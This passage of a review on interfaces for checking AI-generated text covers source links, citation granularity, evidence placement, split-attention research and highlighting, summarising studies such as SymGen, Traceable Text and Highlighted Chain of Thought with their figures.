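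The theory also predicts when people stop reading. The best time to leave a source is when it yields less per minute than the person could expect on average elsewhere. Pirolli and Card show that if a system puts the most relevant items first, people gain more per minute and should spend less time on each collection. That suits someone gathering facts, but a reviewer who suspects that a claim has no support must keep reading while finding nothing, as the doctor did with Mrs Hale's allergies. Someone following the theory's rule would have stopped long before the end. Precise links may therefore help readers confirm supported claims faster but make them less inclined to search for what the links leave out.

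### SymGen: links to table cells

*Towards verifiable text generation with symbolic references* (Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues, 2023) introduced SymGen, a method for generating text from structured data, such as a summary of a basketball game from its statistics. Instead of "Portland", the model writes the name of a data field, "visitor.city". A separate program then looks up each field and inserts its value, so the reader sees normal prose. When the reader moves the mouse over a number, a small box names the field and the interface highlights the cell in the table. The model can also write a calculation, such as adding the points from the first two quarters to get the half-time score, and the result stays linked to both numbers.

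Because the program copies the values, the model can't misquote the table. It can still choose the wrong field or write something false around a correct number. In summaries of 20 games, three of the researchers judged that more than 99% of the references pointed to the right field. A simpler method, which searched the finished text for values from the table, got only 35% to 46% right. A game has over 600 fields on average, so the same number can appear in many cells.

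That failure matters for tools that add links by matching text after the AI has produced its answer. *Using a Human-AI Teaming Approach to Create and Curate Scientific Datasets* (2026) describes SCILIRE, a system that helps scientists build datasets from papers. SCILIRE compares each cell of an AI-extracted table with the source document by approximate text matching and displays the strength of the match. A strong match shows that the document contains similar text, but a number may match in the wrong place. SCILIRE also retrieves three paragraphs that may support the cell, which gives the expert a chance to notice a wrong match.

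Torroba Hennigen and colleagues recruited 60 people online to test whether SymGen helps people check text. Each participant judged four game summaries, two with links and two without, and earned a bonus for every correct verdict. Each summary had a 50% chance of containing an error planted by the researchers, who swapped one field for another whose value differed by no more than two. In a practice example, Stephen Curry was listed with 38 points when he had scored 37. The box over the 38 showed that the number was his team's three-point shooting percentage.

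Participants took 1.98 minutes per summary with links and 2.50 without, a saving of about 20%. They were equally likely to identify errors either way, but with links they felt slightly more confident (4.63 against 4.44 on a five-point scale) and found the task easier (4.14 against 3.63).

### Traceable Text: links from phrase to phrase

Medical notes have no fields to refer to, so links between a note and its summary have to connect passages of text. *Traceable Text* (Kambhamettu, Flores and Head, 2024) places the two side by side and marks each linked claim in the summary in light blue. When the reader points at a claim, the claim and the matching passage in the note both turn a deeper blue. A patient puzzled by a technical phrase in the note can also point at it to see the plain version in the summary.

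GPT-4 wrote the summary, split it into small claims, and then linked each claim to a matching passage in the note. A link therefore points to related text that GPT-4 found afterwards, which may not be the text it drew on when it wrote the claim.

Twenty-one people took part, most of them from a hospital's patient and family advisory council, and the analysis covered the 20 who finished. They answered eight questions about patients' notes, half of them with links. Each question had five options, and participants had to select every right option and no wrong one to be marked correct. For the first four questions, the summaries contained real GPT-4 hallucinations that either contradicted the note or added information that wasn't in it. The researchers designed these questions so that participants had to notice and resolve the discrepancies. For the other four, physicians had checked the summaries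 and links, and participants knew this.

| Summary | Correct without links | Correct with links |
|---|---|---|
| Contained hallucinations | 12.5% | 70% |
| Checked by physicians | 75% | 90% |

The second difference was not statistically significant. Each percentage is based on 40 answers, so the first row shows a rise from 5 correct answers to 28. Participants were also faster with links, taking 1.8 minutes instead of 2.9 when the summary contained hallucinations. Participants without links were nearly always wrong, yet they felt about as sure as those with links, who were mostly right.

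In the last part of the study, participants read notes from their own medical records. Six started from the summary and used the links to look up details, and three of those followed every link. Five who were more used to medical notes started from the note. One participant found an error in their own note, which someone who didn't know the facts could not have found by comparing the summary with the note.

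### Why only one study found a gain in accuracy

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues asked participants whether a text matched a table. Everyone had to consult the table to answer, so links could mainly make the work faster. One participant said that comparing the data without links was still possible but took longer. Kambhamettu and colleagues instead asked about a patient's care, so a participant who trusted the summary could answer from it without noticing that it conflicted with the note.

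Trust can't be the whole explanation. People without links spent almost three minutes on each question, which is long enough to read both the note (typically about 300 words) and the summary (about 150). Some of them therefore probably read the contradicting line and missed the contradiction. A link shows the two phrases at once, so people have less to hold in memory. The study can't separate this benefit from that of prompting people to look at the note at all.

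The questions about patients also narrowed the search for the error. A participant who was asked about a recommended test needed to check only the phrases about tests, which included the error. In the basketball summaries, any of the many numbers could be wrong, so participants had to keep hovering until they found the error or gave up.

The seeded errors were also unusually hard to notice for anyone who relied on the links. When a participant pointed at Curry's 38 points, the interface highlighted a cell that did contain 38, and only the cell's label showed that the claim was wrong. Someone who checked just the number would have thought the claim was correct. When a medical summary contradicts its source, by contrast, a good link leads straight to words that conflict with the claim.

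A table has rows for players and columns for statistics, so people can find a number without reading the rest, but they have to read a medical note. The length of the source explains less, because links should have had more chance to help with a table of hundreds of fields than with a short note.

The rise from 5 correct answers to 28 is unlikely to be due to chance, though all 80 answers came from 20 people and only four notes, and the gain might have been much smaller with other notes. The basketball study had more participants, but only about 60 judgements in each condition involved a summary with an error, so it could easily have missed a true difference of ten percentage points.

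A doctor reading a summary to treat a patient is in much the same position as the people who answered questions about medical notes. An editor looking for mistakes is more like the people who checked basketball summaries, and would probably gain more in speed than in accuracy. A study could test this directly by asking readers of the same documents both kinds of question.

### What a missing or wrong link means

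In Traceable Text, a missing link can warn readers that a claim may have no basis in the note. But the system may also have failed to link a claim that the note supports. *GenProve* (2026), which trains models to cite individual sentences, lists this failure among its remaining errors.

A missing link is a stronger sign that a claim is unsupported when the system links more of the supported claims. Suppose one claim in ten is unsupported and the system never links an unsupported claim. If it links 27% of the supported claims, an unlinked claim has only a 13% chance of being unsupported. That chance rises to 30% if the system links 74% of them, and to 92% if it links 99%. Only at 99% would a reviewer save much time by going straight to the unlinked claims.

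*Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (2025) compares two approaches on FEVER, a collection of claims for fact-checking. Models that cited while writing had 27% coverage, and 94% of their citations were correct. Models that added citations afterwards had 74% coverage, but only 75% of their citations were correct. Adding citations afterwards therefore makes a missing citation more informative, because coverage is higher, but it also produces more wrong citations.

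A link to something obviously irrelevant does little harm, since the reader can see that it is wrong and search elsewhere. A link to a sentence on the same subject that doesn't establish the claim is more dangerous, and *GenProve* describes this error too. Kambhamettu and colleagues warn that such links could make people overestimate how accurate a summary is, but they did not test this. The swapped fields in the basketball study come closest to a test, and people caught those errors about equally often with and without links.

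One remedy is to label the relation between the two passages. *TROVE* (2025) has models trace each sentence to its source sentences and classify the connection, for example as quotation, compression, inference or negation. A correct "negation" label on the lisinopril claim would alert the doctor before they compared the passages, but a wrong label would give them another false assurance.

Experts can also check the links in advance. Of 159 links that clinical informatics fellows checked for Kambhamettu and colleagues, 129 were completely correct, 18 had slight differences in meaning, and 12 were incorrect. One link with a slight difference connected a claim about a "sore throat and cough" to "rhinopharyngitis", which often but not always causes both. Most of the incorrect links arose because the summary contained a hallucination, so an incorrect link is a reason to doubt the claim as well.

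The experts took 10 to 25 minutes to check a summary against its note and propose corrections, which cost $10 to $25 at their pay of $60 an hour. That could be worthwhile for a leaflet that thousands of patients will read, but for a summary that one doctor reads once, it takes far more time than the links save.

### How short the linked passage should be

The shortest links leave the least to read, but they can omit context the reader needs. If a link leads only to the words "had risen to 5.9" in Mrs Hale's letter, the doctor can't tell that the figure is her potassium, which is named earlier in the sentence. *Concise and Sufficient Sub-Sentence Citations for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) shows a cited sentence that is more than half irrelevant, and notes that citations may still omit information about the sentence's subject.

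*LAQuer*, by Hirsch and colleagues, proposes a method for checking any phrase that a reader selects in an answer. A model rewrites the phrase as a statement that makes sense alone (replacing "they" with "consumers", for instance), and the system looks for the exact words in the source that support it. In a small check by the researchers, whole source documents supported 91.5% of such statements from news summaries, but the short passages that the model picked out supported only 39.0%. For answers to questions, the figures were 90.9% and 59.5%. The passages often left out the broader subject. For example, one supported a list of issues in a confirmation hearing but did not show that the hearing was for the Supreme Court.

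Slobodkin and colleagues examined 109 sentences that annotators had marked as unsupported by the short citations. About 42% were partly supported, and the rest of the evidence for these was often in the same source sentence as the cited text or in the next one. An interface that opens the full text around a highlighted passage would let readers find much of this missing evidence.

Models also choose worse evidence when they have to cite small pieces of text. *Are Finer Citations Always Better?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four open-weight models on long documents divided into blocks of 1 to 32 sentences. It compared citations covering similar amounts of text and scored them on whether the cited blocks were relevant and whether together they supported the statement. Scores were lowest for blocks of one or two sentences and usually highest for blocks of four to eight. For Llama-70B,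 when a statement cited 8 to 15 sentences in total, the score rose from 0.37 with single sentences to 0.67 with blocks of eight. The accuracy of the answers barely changed.

Part of that rise comes from the scoring, because a block of eight sentences counts as relevant if any of them is. But the measure of support doesn't have this bias and also tended to be highest at intermediate sizes. A more serious limitation for interface design is that Wang and colleagues left out statements that cited only one sentence, where a precise link should help a reader most. In the 8-to-15 range, models citing single sentences cited about nine scattered sentences per statement, and only 30% to 39% were relevant. A reader would probably prefer one paragraph to nine separate sentences. The researchers did not time any readers, and they call the effect on human checking an open question.

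The same trade-off appears in *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026), which has models put exact quotations into their citations. For one model, Qwen, the score for citing the right passage rose from 6 to 24 out of 100, but the score for citing the right documents fell from 58 to 49.

*Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) describes BLIP, a system that repeatedly removes text from a document and asks the model the same question again, until removing any more would change the answer. On average, the remaining text was between 3% and 12% of the document. Eight people rated these passages 4.75 out of 5 for usefulness, compared with 3.1 for passages from an ordinary search system. When they had no passage, or a poor one, they often used keyword search instead, typically trying two searches and skimming 18 matches. The study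 did not measure whether they caught more errors.

A passage can contain an answer without supporting it. For a question about the year a paper appeared, one of BLIP's passages gave the same year, but as the date of a different paper in the reference list. The model accepts such a passage because the answer matches, so BLIP can offer several passages and leaves the reader to reject those that don't support the answer.

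## Where the evidence sits on the screen

Even with a precise link, a designer has to choose where the linked passage appears. When the doctor clicks on "halved her lisinopril", the line from the ward's letter could open directly under the claim, in a column beside the summary, in a small pop-up box, in a list at the end, or in another browser tab. The words are the same in every case, but their placement affects how much of the claim the doctor has to remember on the way to the evidence and how much effort it takes to look back.

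### Five placements

| Where the evidence is | What the reviewer has to remember | What each look back costs |
|---|---|---|
| Within the answer, under the claim | Almost nothing, because both texts are in view | A short eye movement |
| Beside the answer | The detail in question, until the eyes reach the right line | A longer eye movement, and finding the place again |
| In a pop-up | The detail, if the box covers the claim | A mouse movement or a tap |
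| At the end of the answer | The claim and its citation number, while scrolling | Scrolling down, then back up to the sentence |
| In another tab or document | The whole claim, while the page loads and during the search for the passage | Switching windows and finding the place in both |

Quoting the evidence within the answer makes comparison easy, but it lengthens the answer for readers who have no doubts. A column beside the answer needs a wide screen. If the column holds the whole letter, the doctor still has to find the relevant line, which is why Traceable Text, the tool for medical notes, highlights the matching passage. A pop-up takes up no space until someone opens it, but it usually shows one source at a time, so a doctor comparing two letters has to remember the first while reading the second.

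A list of sources at the end of an answer keeps the text uncluttered. In a long conversation, though, every answer has its own list, and the sources for an early claim may be several screens away. Another tab is the least convenient place to compare two sentences, but it shows the whole document, which a doctor needs to see to be sure that a letter doesn't mention an allergy anywhere.

Most products show references in more than one place. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, examined nine AI assistants in July 2025. All nine placed references in the text, six also had a sidebar, five had a list at the bottom and two had one at the top. Seven showed a preview when the user pointed at a reference. Companies keep changing these designs. In July 2026, Search Engine Roundtable reported that Google was testing citation cards at the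 bottom of answers in its AI Mode, while OpenAI was testing a box that opens over ChatGPT's answer.

An AI answer can place a citation next to a claim but leave the evidence far from it. *Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document Summary Verification* (2026) describes how ChatGPT and NotebookLM, Google's tool for questions about a user's own documents, put citations in the text and list the source files in a side panel.

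### Looking again or relying on memory

Small differences in how long it takes to look at the evidence add up. Suppose an answer contains 20 claims and the reviewer looks at the evidence three times for each. With the evidence beside the answer, each look might take one second, or 60 seconds in total. If the reviewer has to scroll or switch tabs, each look might take six seconds, or 360 seconds in total. Looking only once per claim would cut this to 120 seconds, but the reviewer would then have to compare from memory.

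A doctor checking the claim "On 5 March the ward halved her lisinopril because of a rash" against a letter can look at the letter three times, checking the date, the change and the reason one at a time. Looking only once means remembering all three while reading it. The letter matches the claim on the date and the drug, which makes it easy to assume that it matches on everything.

The shortcut can also make distant evidence look nearly as good as close evidence when a study measures only time. The study would find that distant evidence added 60 seconds to the check (120 against 60), when equally careful checking would have added 300. People may also miss more errors because they check less carefully, and timing alone would not show this.

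Laboratory experiments show that people rely more on memory when looking takes more effort. Ballard, Hayhoe and Pelz (1995) had people copy a pattern of coloured blocks on a screen. When the pattern was close, people often looked at it twice for a single block, once for the colour and once for the position. They could easily have remembered both, but looking again took less effort. When the experimenters moved the pattern further away, people looked back less and remembered more.

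Gray and Fu (2004) found that people relied on memory even when looking information up took only slightly more effort, and that this led to more mistakes. Their participants programmed a simulated video recorder, and some had to move the mouse and click to uncover the details of the programme they were recording. People did not seem to choose to rely on memory deliberately. A pop-up takes almost as much effort, since the reviewer has to move the mouse to see the evidence and it disappears afterwards.

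*The influence of spatial distance and signaling on the split-attention effect* (Cammeraat, Rop and de Koning, 2020) reviews several more experiments of this kind. When people searched for differences between two displays that were further apart, they switched their gaze less often, looked longer each time and took longer overall. Bauhoff, Huff and Schwan (2012) also found fewer gaze shifts at greater distances, using material closer to what students see in class. Pouw, Rop and colleagues (2019) asked people to judge how similar two cards were, each with symbols that varied in shape, number and colour. When the cards were further apart, people took longer and the task put more load on their working memory.

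People did not compare sentences with their sources in any of these experiments, and the results for sentences may differ. People usually remember the meaning of a sentence much better than its wording, so a reviewer who works from memory can probably still spot a claim about the wrong drug. The errors they miss are probably those in a single word or digit, such as "halved" for "stopped" or 5.6 for 5.9.

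### Split attention and spatial contiguity

Educational psychologists have studied the distance between related pieces of information since the early 1990s, though in people learning material rather than checking answers. Chandler and Sweller (1991) tested electrical engineering material in an industrial training programme. The conventional version had a diagram and a separate explanation, and neither made sense without the other. The revised version placed each piece of the explanation at the part of the diagram it described. Over three months, trainees did better with the revised version.

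Chandler and Sweller argued that the conventional layout splits the learner's attention. The learner reads a phrase, holds it in working memory while searching the diagram for the matching part, and then has to find the way back to the text. This search is extraneous load, which takes up capacity the learner needs to understand the circuit. Psychologists call the resulting loss the split-attention effect. In his research on learning, Richard Mayer described the corresponding benefit as the spatial contiguity principle, which holds that people learn more when matching words and pictures are close together.

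In another experiment, Chandler and Sweller found no advantage for the integrated version when learners could understand the material without combining its parts. A reader can likewise understand an AI answer such as "the ward halved her lisinopril" without the letter, but has to compare the two to check the claim. Having the evidence close by may therefore help little when a reader only wants to understand an answer, but it should help more when the reader wants to check it.

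*Spatial Contiguity and Spatial Split-Attention Effects in Multimedia Learning Environments* (Cenkci and Schroeder, 2018) is a meta-analysis of 58 comparisons with 2,426 participants. Integrated layouts had an average advantage over separated ones of g = 0.63, where g is the difference between the group means divided by the spread of individual scores. At that size, the average learner with an integrated layout scores higher than about 74% of learners with a separated one.

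The average effect of placement combines a larger effect for complex material with a smaller one for simple material. Beege, Wirzberger and colleagues (2019), in *Spatial Continuity Effect vs. Spatial Contiguity Failure*, cite an earlier meta-analysis by Ginns (2006), in which the effect was 0.78 for complex material and 0.28, which was not statistically significant, for simple material. They add that the 2018 meta-analysis supports this pattern. Material is complex if learners have to consider many elements together, as with grammar, and simple if they can learn each element separately, as with vocabulary. By that standard, checking a date is simple and checking whether three laboratory values together justify stopping a drug is complex, so placement should matter more for the laboratory values.

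#### Failed replications

Cammeraat and colleagues tested whether distance itself causes the effect. They used a diagram of a car's brakes with a 73-word text, as Johnson and Mayer had in 2012. In that earlier study, students were better at applying what they had read to new problems when the text was integrated with the diagram. In Cammeraat and colleagues' first experiment, 107 students studied the page for 50 seconds with the text either 10 or 410 pixels from the diagram, a difference of about 11 centimetres on the screen. Students without colour cues had the same average score on the new problems at both distances (1.81) and reported the same average mental effort (6.00 on a nine-point scale).

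In the second experiment, Cammeraat and colleagues compared Johnson and Mayer's original layouts, with 140 participants recruited online. The average score was 2.10 with the integrated text and 1.86 with the separated text, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. If the true effect were as large as the average in the meta-analysis, a study of this size would probably have detected it. One failed replication doesn't outweigh 58 comparisons, but it suggests that the benefit is much smaller for some material, including a short text that people can read in less than a minute.

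A third test by Pouw and colleagues, run after the two with cards, helps to explain the conflict. It used a lesson on the nervous system. Distance had slowed people down when they compared cards, but it made no difference to what they learned from the lesson or to the effort they reported. A learner can understand the text, then the picture, and combine the two later, whereas someone comparing cards needs the exact details of both at once. Checking a claim is more like comparing cards, so a learning experiment that finds no effect of distance is weak evidence that distance is harmless to reviewers.

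All of these experiments are also limited as evidence about tabs. Cammeraat and colleagues placed the text and diagram as far apart as their screen allowed, but both were always visible. Participants never had to scroll, wait for a page or lose sight of one while they looked at the other.

#### Whether evidence can be too close

Beege and colleagues questioned whether moving labels closer to a picture is always better. It also moves the labels closer to one another, so learners may start jumping between unrelated labels. The researchers call this harm spatial contiguity failure.

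Researchers tested the idea on 98 students, who studied a picture of a synapse with 21 text labels. For three groups, lines connected the labels to the picture and were on average 1.9, 4.3 or 6.7 centimetres long. A fourth group saw the text in a separate block. The table shows the share of questions that students answered correctly, adjusted for prior knowledge and spatial ability.

| Labels | Questions on stated facts | Questions that required understanding |
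|---|---|---|
| Near (1.9 cm) | 60% | 42% |
| Medium (4.3 cm) | 57% | 48% |
| Far (6.7 cm) | 47% | 24% |
| Separate block | 53% | 32% |

On the questions that required understanding, participants did significantly better with labels at the medium distance than with near and far labels combined. Most of that gap comes from the far labels. Scores for medium labels were only six percentage points higher than for near labels, and each score had a standard error of about four points, so the experiment is only weak evidence that labels can be too close. In a second experiment, 85 students again did best with the medium distance, on both kinds of question. That makes the idea more plausible but doesn't show at what distance labels become too close.

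Students who saw the labels in a separate block did not do significantly worse than students who saw the three integrated layouts combined. One likely reason is that the labels described numbered steps, which students could read in order in the separate block but which were scattered around the picture in the integrated layouts. *Corrigendum* (Beege, Wirzberger and colleagues, 2020) corrected the figures first published for this test, but the conclusion did not change.

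A distance of 11 centimetres made no difference in the brake experiment, but two and a half centimetres seem to have made a large difference here. The number of matches may explain this. Students reading about brakes had to relate one short text to the diagram, while students studying the synapse had to match 21 labels to their places in the picture. An AI answer with twenty cited claims is more like the synapse task, and readers could confuse neighbouring sources in the same way if twenty source cards were crowded into a column.

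### What an eye tracker records

Much of this research relies on eye trackers, which record, many times a second, where a person is looking on a screen. Brückner, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Epistemic Network Analyses of Economics Students' Graph Understanding*, explain the main measures. A fixation is a short period when the gaze rests on one spot, and a saccade is the quick jump to the next fixation. Researchers divide the screen into areas of interest, such as the text and the picture, and count a transition whenever the gaze moves from one area to another.

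Researchers usually justify these measures with the eye-mind assumption, that people are thinking about whatever they are looking at. On this view, a transition between text and picture is a sign that the person is trying to connect the two, and some studies have found that students who make more of these transitions learn more. If the same were true of checking, researchers could use gaze shifts between a claim and its source to measure how thoroughly someone checks.

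The number of gaze shifts is hard to interpret without knowing the task. Morita and Fukuya (2025), in *Integrative processing of text and multiple maps in multimedia learning*, had 36 students study a page about an invented island, with text on the left and five maps on the right. Students who shifted their gaze more often from one map to another understood the material better (a correlation of 0.45). Shifts between the maps and the text had almost no relation to understanding (0.13). The questions were about causes, such as why the country had a small population, and students had to compare rainfall, land use and cities across the maps to answer them.

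More shifts can also be a sign that a reader is struggling. Brückner and colleagues tracked the gaze of 23 economics students as they solved eight problems with line graphs. Students who got a problem wrong shifted their gaze from the question to the graph more often than those who got it right. They seem to have had difficulty working out from the question what to look for in the graph. A reviewer who keeps looking back and forth between a claim and a guideline may be checking carefully or may be confused.

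Instruction can also affect gaze shifts. Jian (2018), in *Reading Instructions Influence Cognitive Processes of Illustrated Text Reading Not Subject Perception*, gave 62 ten-year-olds the same illustrated page about flowers. The half who first had a short lesson on how to read illustrations together with text spent twice as long on the illustrations, made more shifts between matching parts and scored higher on the test than the other half. By contrast, in Pouw and colleagues' lesson on the nervous system, students with the integrated layout made more attempts to connect text and picture but learned no more than the other students.

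When a reviewer misses an error in an AI answer, an eye tracker could most usefully show whether they ever looked at the line that contradicts the claim. This would distinguish a failure to find the evidence from a failure to compare it with the claim or make the right decision, but gaze data alone can't distinguish the last two.

Allawati, McKay and colleagues (2026), in *An Eye Tracking Study*, came close to collecting such data. They tracked the eyes of 36 people using search pages with an AI Overview at the top, and found that they engaged significantly more with the overview than with the ordinary results below it. But the researchers had to remove the reference links from the overviews because they caused problems with the equipment, so they could not observe anyone checking a source.

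### Experiments that move only the sources

Comparing existing products can't isolate the effect of placement, because they differ in several ways besides layout. Ouyang and Narechania had 12 students judge the accuracy of answers from the nine assistants. The students pointed at references (about 22%) and clicked on them (about 12%) most often in ChatGPT. But ChatGPT also gave 9.5 references per answer, compared with 2.1 for DeepSeek.

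Two experiments kept the system the same and varied where the sources appeared. In *Not All Transparency Is Equal*, He and Liu (2025) asked 394 Americans to write a short essay on a policy question, such as whether the government should provide universal health care, with the help of an AI system that searched the web. Each source had a card showing its title, its website and a snippet of text. Four groups saw the cards in different places: a list hidden until they clicked a button above the answer, pop-ups, a list at the end, or a sidebar with each card level with its citation. A fifth group saw no sources.

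*Seeing to Think?* (He and Liu, 2026) repeated the four layouts with sources in a new experiment with 372 participants, who also had to cite at least four sources in their essays. The first three columns of figures are averages per participant. The last column is the share of participants' next actions after writing that were pointing at or clicking on a source.

| Source cards | Times the mouse was over a card | Sources opened | Seconds spent reading them | Went from writing to a source |
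|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden list | 5.5 | 4.5 | 69 | 32% |
| Pop-up | 6.2 | 1.2 | 23 | 39% |
| End of answer | 26.0 | 2.2 | 41 | 42% |
| Sidebar | 33.1 | 2.6 | 52 | 52% |

The last column fits the laboratory work. Participants turned from their writing to a source most often with the sidebar, where looking took the least effort. However, a mouse can pass over a visible card by accident, which inflates the figures for the sidebar and the list at the end. Participants could also read a visible card without moving the mouse over it, and the software would not have recorded that.

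People opened the most sources with the hidden list and the fewest with the pop-up. The order was the same in the first experiment, with 0.85 clicks per person for the hidden list and 0.32 for the pop-up. With the hidden list, a citation in the text gave no information until someone clicked it, so many of those clicks may only have been attempts to find out what the source was. The pop-up showed this without a click. But if the snippet shows only that the source is on the right topic, people may be satisfied and not open the page, where they would have found no support for the claim.

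Participants read only briefly in every layout. The longest average was 69 seconds, in sessions that typically lasted about 23 minutes, and a few people did most of the reading. Participants had also watched a video on how to use the sources, so people using such a system at home would probably open fewer of them.

He and Liu then had an AI model score the essays for critical thinking. Essays written with the sidebar scored lower than those written with the hidden list when the AI system had shown few citations, and higher when it had shown many. Based on the coefficients, the crossover was at roughly 20 citations per session. Participants saw about 26 on average, so the two layouts scored about the same at a typical number of citations. He and Liu suggest that a sidebar works as an external memory that becomes useful once there is a lot to keep track of. That is plausible, but they did not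 control the number of citations. Participants who asked more questions would generally have seen more citations, and may have written different essays for other reasons.

Of the eight scores, the one closest to checking measured how well an essay evaluated the strength of its evidence. As citations increased, only essays written with the pop-up improved significantly on this score relative to those written with the hidden list. Comparing three layouts on eight scores could produce a few significant results by chance, so the finding that sidebars help people combine sources while pop-ups help people judge them needs another test.

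Layout had no significant effect on trust in the second experiment. In the first, participants' agreement with the position they had read about rose more in the sidebar group than in the group without sources. If that result holds up, sources that stay in view may persuade people who don't read them, much as unread citations slightly raised trust in the experiments by Ding and colleagues and by Li and Aral.

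Neither experiment measured whether participants noticed an unsupported claim. The AI system also wrote new answers for each participant, so the four groups saw similar but not identical content. The average number of citations was almost the same in every group.

A much smaller study did use fixed answers. In *Will Gen Z users look for evidence to verify QA System-generated answers?*, Gayen, Demner-Fushman and Gupta (2025) gave eight student interns health questions with prepared answers, and put the links either after each sentence or together at the end. They also varied the pictures and icons. The interface had no significant effect on the quality of the interns' health decisions. Any effect of layout would have been far smaller than the differences between people, since one intern made 67 of the 109 clicks on links and another made none. The interns preferred to read the whole answer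 first, with the links at the end. The three who consistently followed links were also the only three who said they didn't trust the answers, which suggests that they checked the evidence because they doubted the answers, wherever the links were.

Two tools put the evidence closer to where people check the answer, and their tests measured accuracy or the time to a correct verdict. *PageGuide* (2026) describes a browser extension that shows the evidence for an AI answer in the web page itself. In a test with 92 users, accuracy rose from 65% to 77%, and the average time fell from 73 to 67 seconds. When the evidence was text, accuracy rose from 67% to 81% with no change in time. But one participant in the comparison condition complained of seeing only the output, so the gain may come from pointing out the evidence at all rather than from where it appears.

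*HANSEL* (2026) presents a tool for checking the work of web agents, AI systems that browse websites on a user's behalf. The tool shows interactive copies of the relevant pages next to the agent's answer. In the 88 trials that ended in a correct verdict, participants were faster with the tool. Moves from the evidence views to an ordinary browser had a frequency of 13.3%, and moves back had a frequency of 6.8%, so participants who went to look at the live site often finished the check there. Because the timing covers only trials with correct verdicts, it doesn't show whether people who stayed with the evidence views missed anything that the full website would have shown them.

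## Highlighting speeds up checking and can hide errors

A reviewer who has the evidence next to the answer still has to find the right line. If the sentence about lisinopril is already highlighted in yellow when the doctor opens Mrs Hale's letter, the doctor can find it immediately. Educational psychologists use the term signalling for colour, arrows and other cues that direct attention to what matters. They think signalling helps because it shortens the visual search, which leaves more working memory for understanding.

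### Signalling in lessons

*The Influence of Signaling on the Disfluency Effect in Multimedia Learning* (Lai and Zhang, 2021) cites a meta-analysis that found signalling helps learners fairly consistently. The paper's own experiment suggests that the benefit depends on what the test measures. Lai and Zhang gave 64 students who knew little about the weather a five-page lesson on how lightning forms. Half of the students saw the key content in colour, and half of each group got text that was deliberately hard to read.

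With clear text, students who had colour cues gave an average of 2.72 acceptable answers to questions that required them to apply the lesson, compared with 1.50 for students without cues. The difference is about one standard deviation, but there were only 16 students per group. With hard-to-read text, the cues made no difference. The cues also did not help students recall the lesson. Students with cues wrote down about 7.9 of its 19 main ideas and the others about 9.1, a gap that could be due to chance. Eye tracking showed that the cues drew attention to the marked content.

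Software that highlights an AI answer usually can't locate the errors, so it can direct a reviewer to the wrong place. Highlighting a lesson is different because its writer knows which parts matter, and everything in it is meant to be true.

### Good and bad highlights

*Understanding the Impact of Text Highlighting in Crowdsourcing Tasks* (Ramírez, Baez and colleagues, 2019) reports experiments that more closely resemble checking. Online workers sorted documents by answering a question about each one, such as whether a research abstract described a study of technology for social interaction, or whether a product review was about a book. The researchers had rated the highlights in advance as good if they contained enough information for the right decision, and bad if they could lead the reader to the wrong one.

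Useful highlights saved time but did not significantly improve accuracy. In the first experiment, with 1,337 workers, the median time for a product review fell from 15.6 seconds without highlights to 9.5 seconds when every highlight was useful. In a second experiment with long abstracts, where 83% of the highlights were useful, highlighting reduced the median time by 34% in one version of the task and 44% in another. Median accuracy was 67% both with and without highlights.

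Bad highlights could make people less accurate. On the question about social technology, workers without highlights had an F1 score of 0.72, on a scale from 0 to 1 that counts both false alarms and misses against them. The score was 0.73 to 0.74 for abstracts with good highlights, but between 0.18 and 0.55 for abstracts with bad ones. The size of this drop is uncertain, because the bad highlights were on different abstracts and F1 tends to be lower when the right answer is yes for few documents in a set. But for product reviews, workers were also significantly less accurate when only a third of the documents had useful highlights than in every other condition.

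Workers whose highlights were all useless were often faster than those who saw a mixture of useful and useless ones. Ramírez and colleagues think the faster workers learned to ignore the highlights. A reviewer can't ignore them as easily when the highlighter is right most of the time.

The researchers also tried three automatic highlighters, and between 18% and 62% of the highlights were useful, depending on the program and the task. One program searched each document for the passage that best answered the question and highlighted something even when the document contained no answer. For the claim that Mrs Hale has no allergies, such a program might highlight the sentence about stopping lisinopril, and a hurried doctor could take that sentence as support.

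### Highlighted Chain of Thought

Chain-of-thought prompting gets a language model to write out its reasoning step by step before it answers. Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) added highlights to this reasoning in *HoT* and called the method Highlighted Chain of Thought. One of their problems asks how long a fog bank will take to cover a city 85 miles across if it covers 5 miles every 241 minutes. The model first repeats the question with numbered tags around the key facts, such as "85 miles". It then writes its solution with the same tags around those facts wherever it uses them. A program turns the tags into colours, so a reader can match each fact in the solution with its source in the question.

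The model learns the format from eight worked examples in the prompt. In the examples that the researchers tagged by hand, a phrase counted as a key fact if the question could not be answered without it, and every tag in the answer had to match one in the question. The tags also made the models more accurate on most tasks. The question is the evidence a reviewer checks the answer against, and the colours link the two on a single page.

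To test whether the colours help people check answers, the researchers had 63 students each judge 10 responses as correct or incorrect, with at most two minutes per response and no scratch paper. The responses answered arithmetic problems and questions about short passages, and half the responses in the pool were correct. One group saw the responses with the colours, and the other saw the same responses without them.

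| | Without highlights | With highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per response | 62.38 s | 47.26 s |
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 78.82% | 84.48% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 72.21% | 54.83% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.39 | 1.14 |
| Threshold (c) | −0.11 | −0.45 |

The sensitivity and threshold values in the last two rows are approximate because they are calculated from group averages. Students with highlights accepted more right answers and more wrong ones, and they seem to have been somewhat worse at telling the two apart. They took about a quarter less time but accepted 45% of the wrong answers, compared with 28% for the other group.

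The loss of accuracy on wrong answers is more certain than the gain on correct ones. Scores varied widely between students. If the two groups were about the same size, the gain is smaller than its standard error and could easily be due to chance, while the loss is about 2.6 times its standard error and is much less likely to be.

The scoring rule may have exaggerated the loss on wrong answers, however. When a student ran out of time, Nguyen and colleagues recorded the student as having judged the answer "incorrect". Students without highlights were slower, so they probably ran out of time more often, which would have given them credit for rejecting wrong answers they had not finished checking. The same rule would have lowered their scores on correct answers, so it may explain part of the apparent gain from highlights.

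### When the time saved is worth the errors

Half of the responses in the study were wrong, but most AI systems are wrong less often. The next table applies the students' accuracy rates to systems with different error rates.

| Share of AI answers that are right | Overall accuracy without highlights | Overall accuracy with highlights | Wrong answers accepted per 1,000, without | Wrong answers accepted per 1,000, with |
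|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75.5% | 69.7% | 139 | 226 |
| 75% | 77.2% | 77.1% | 69 | 113 |
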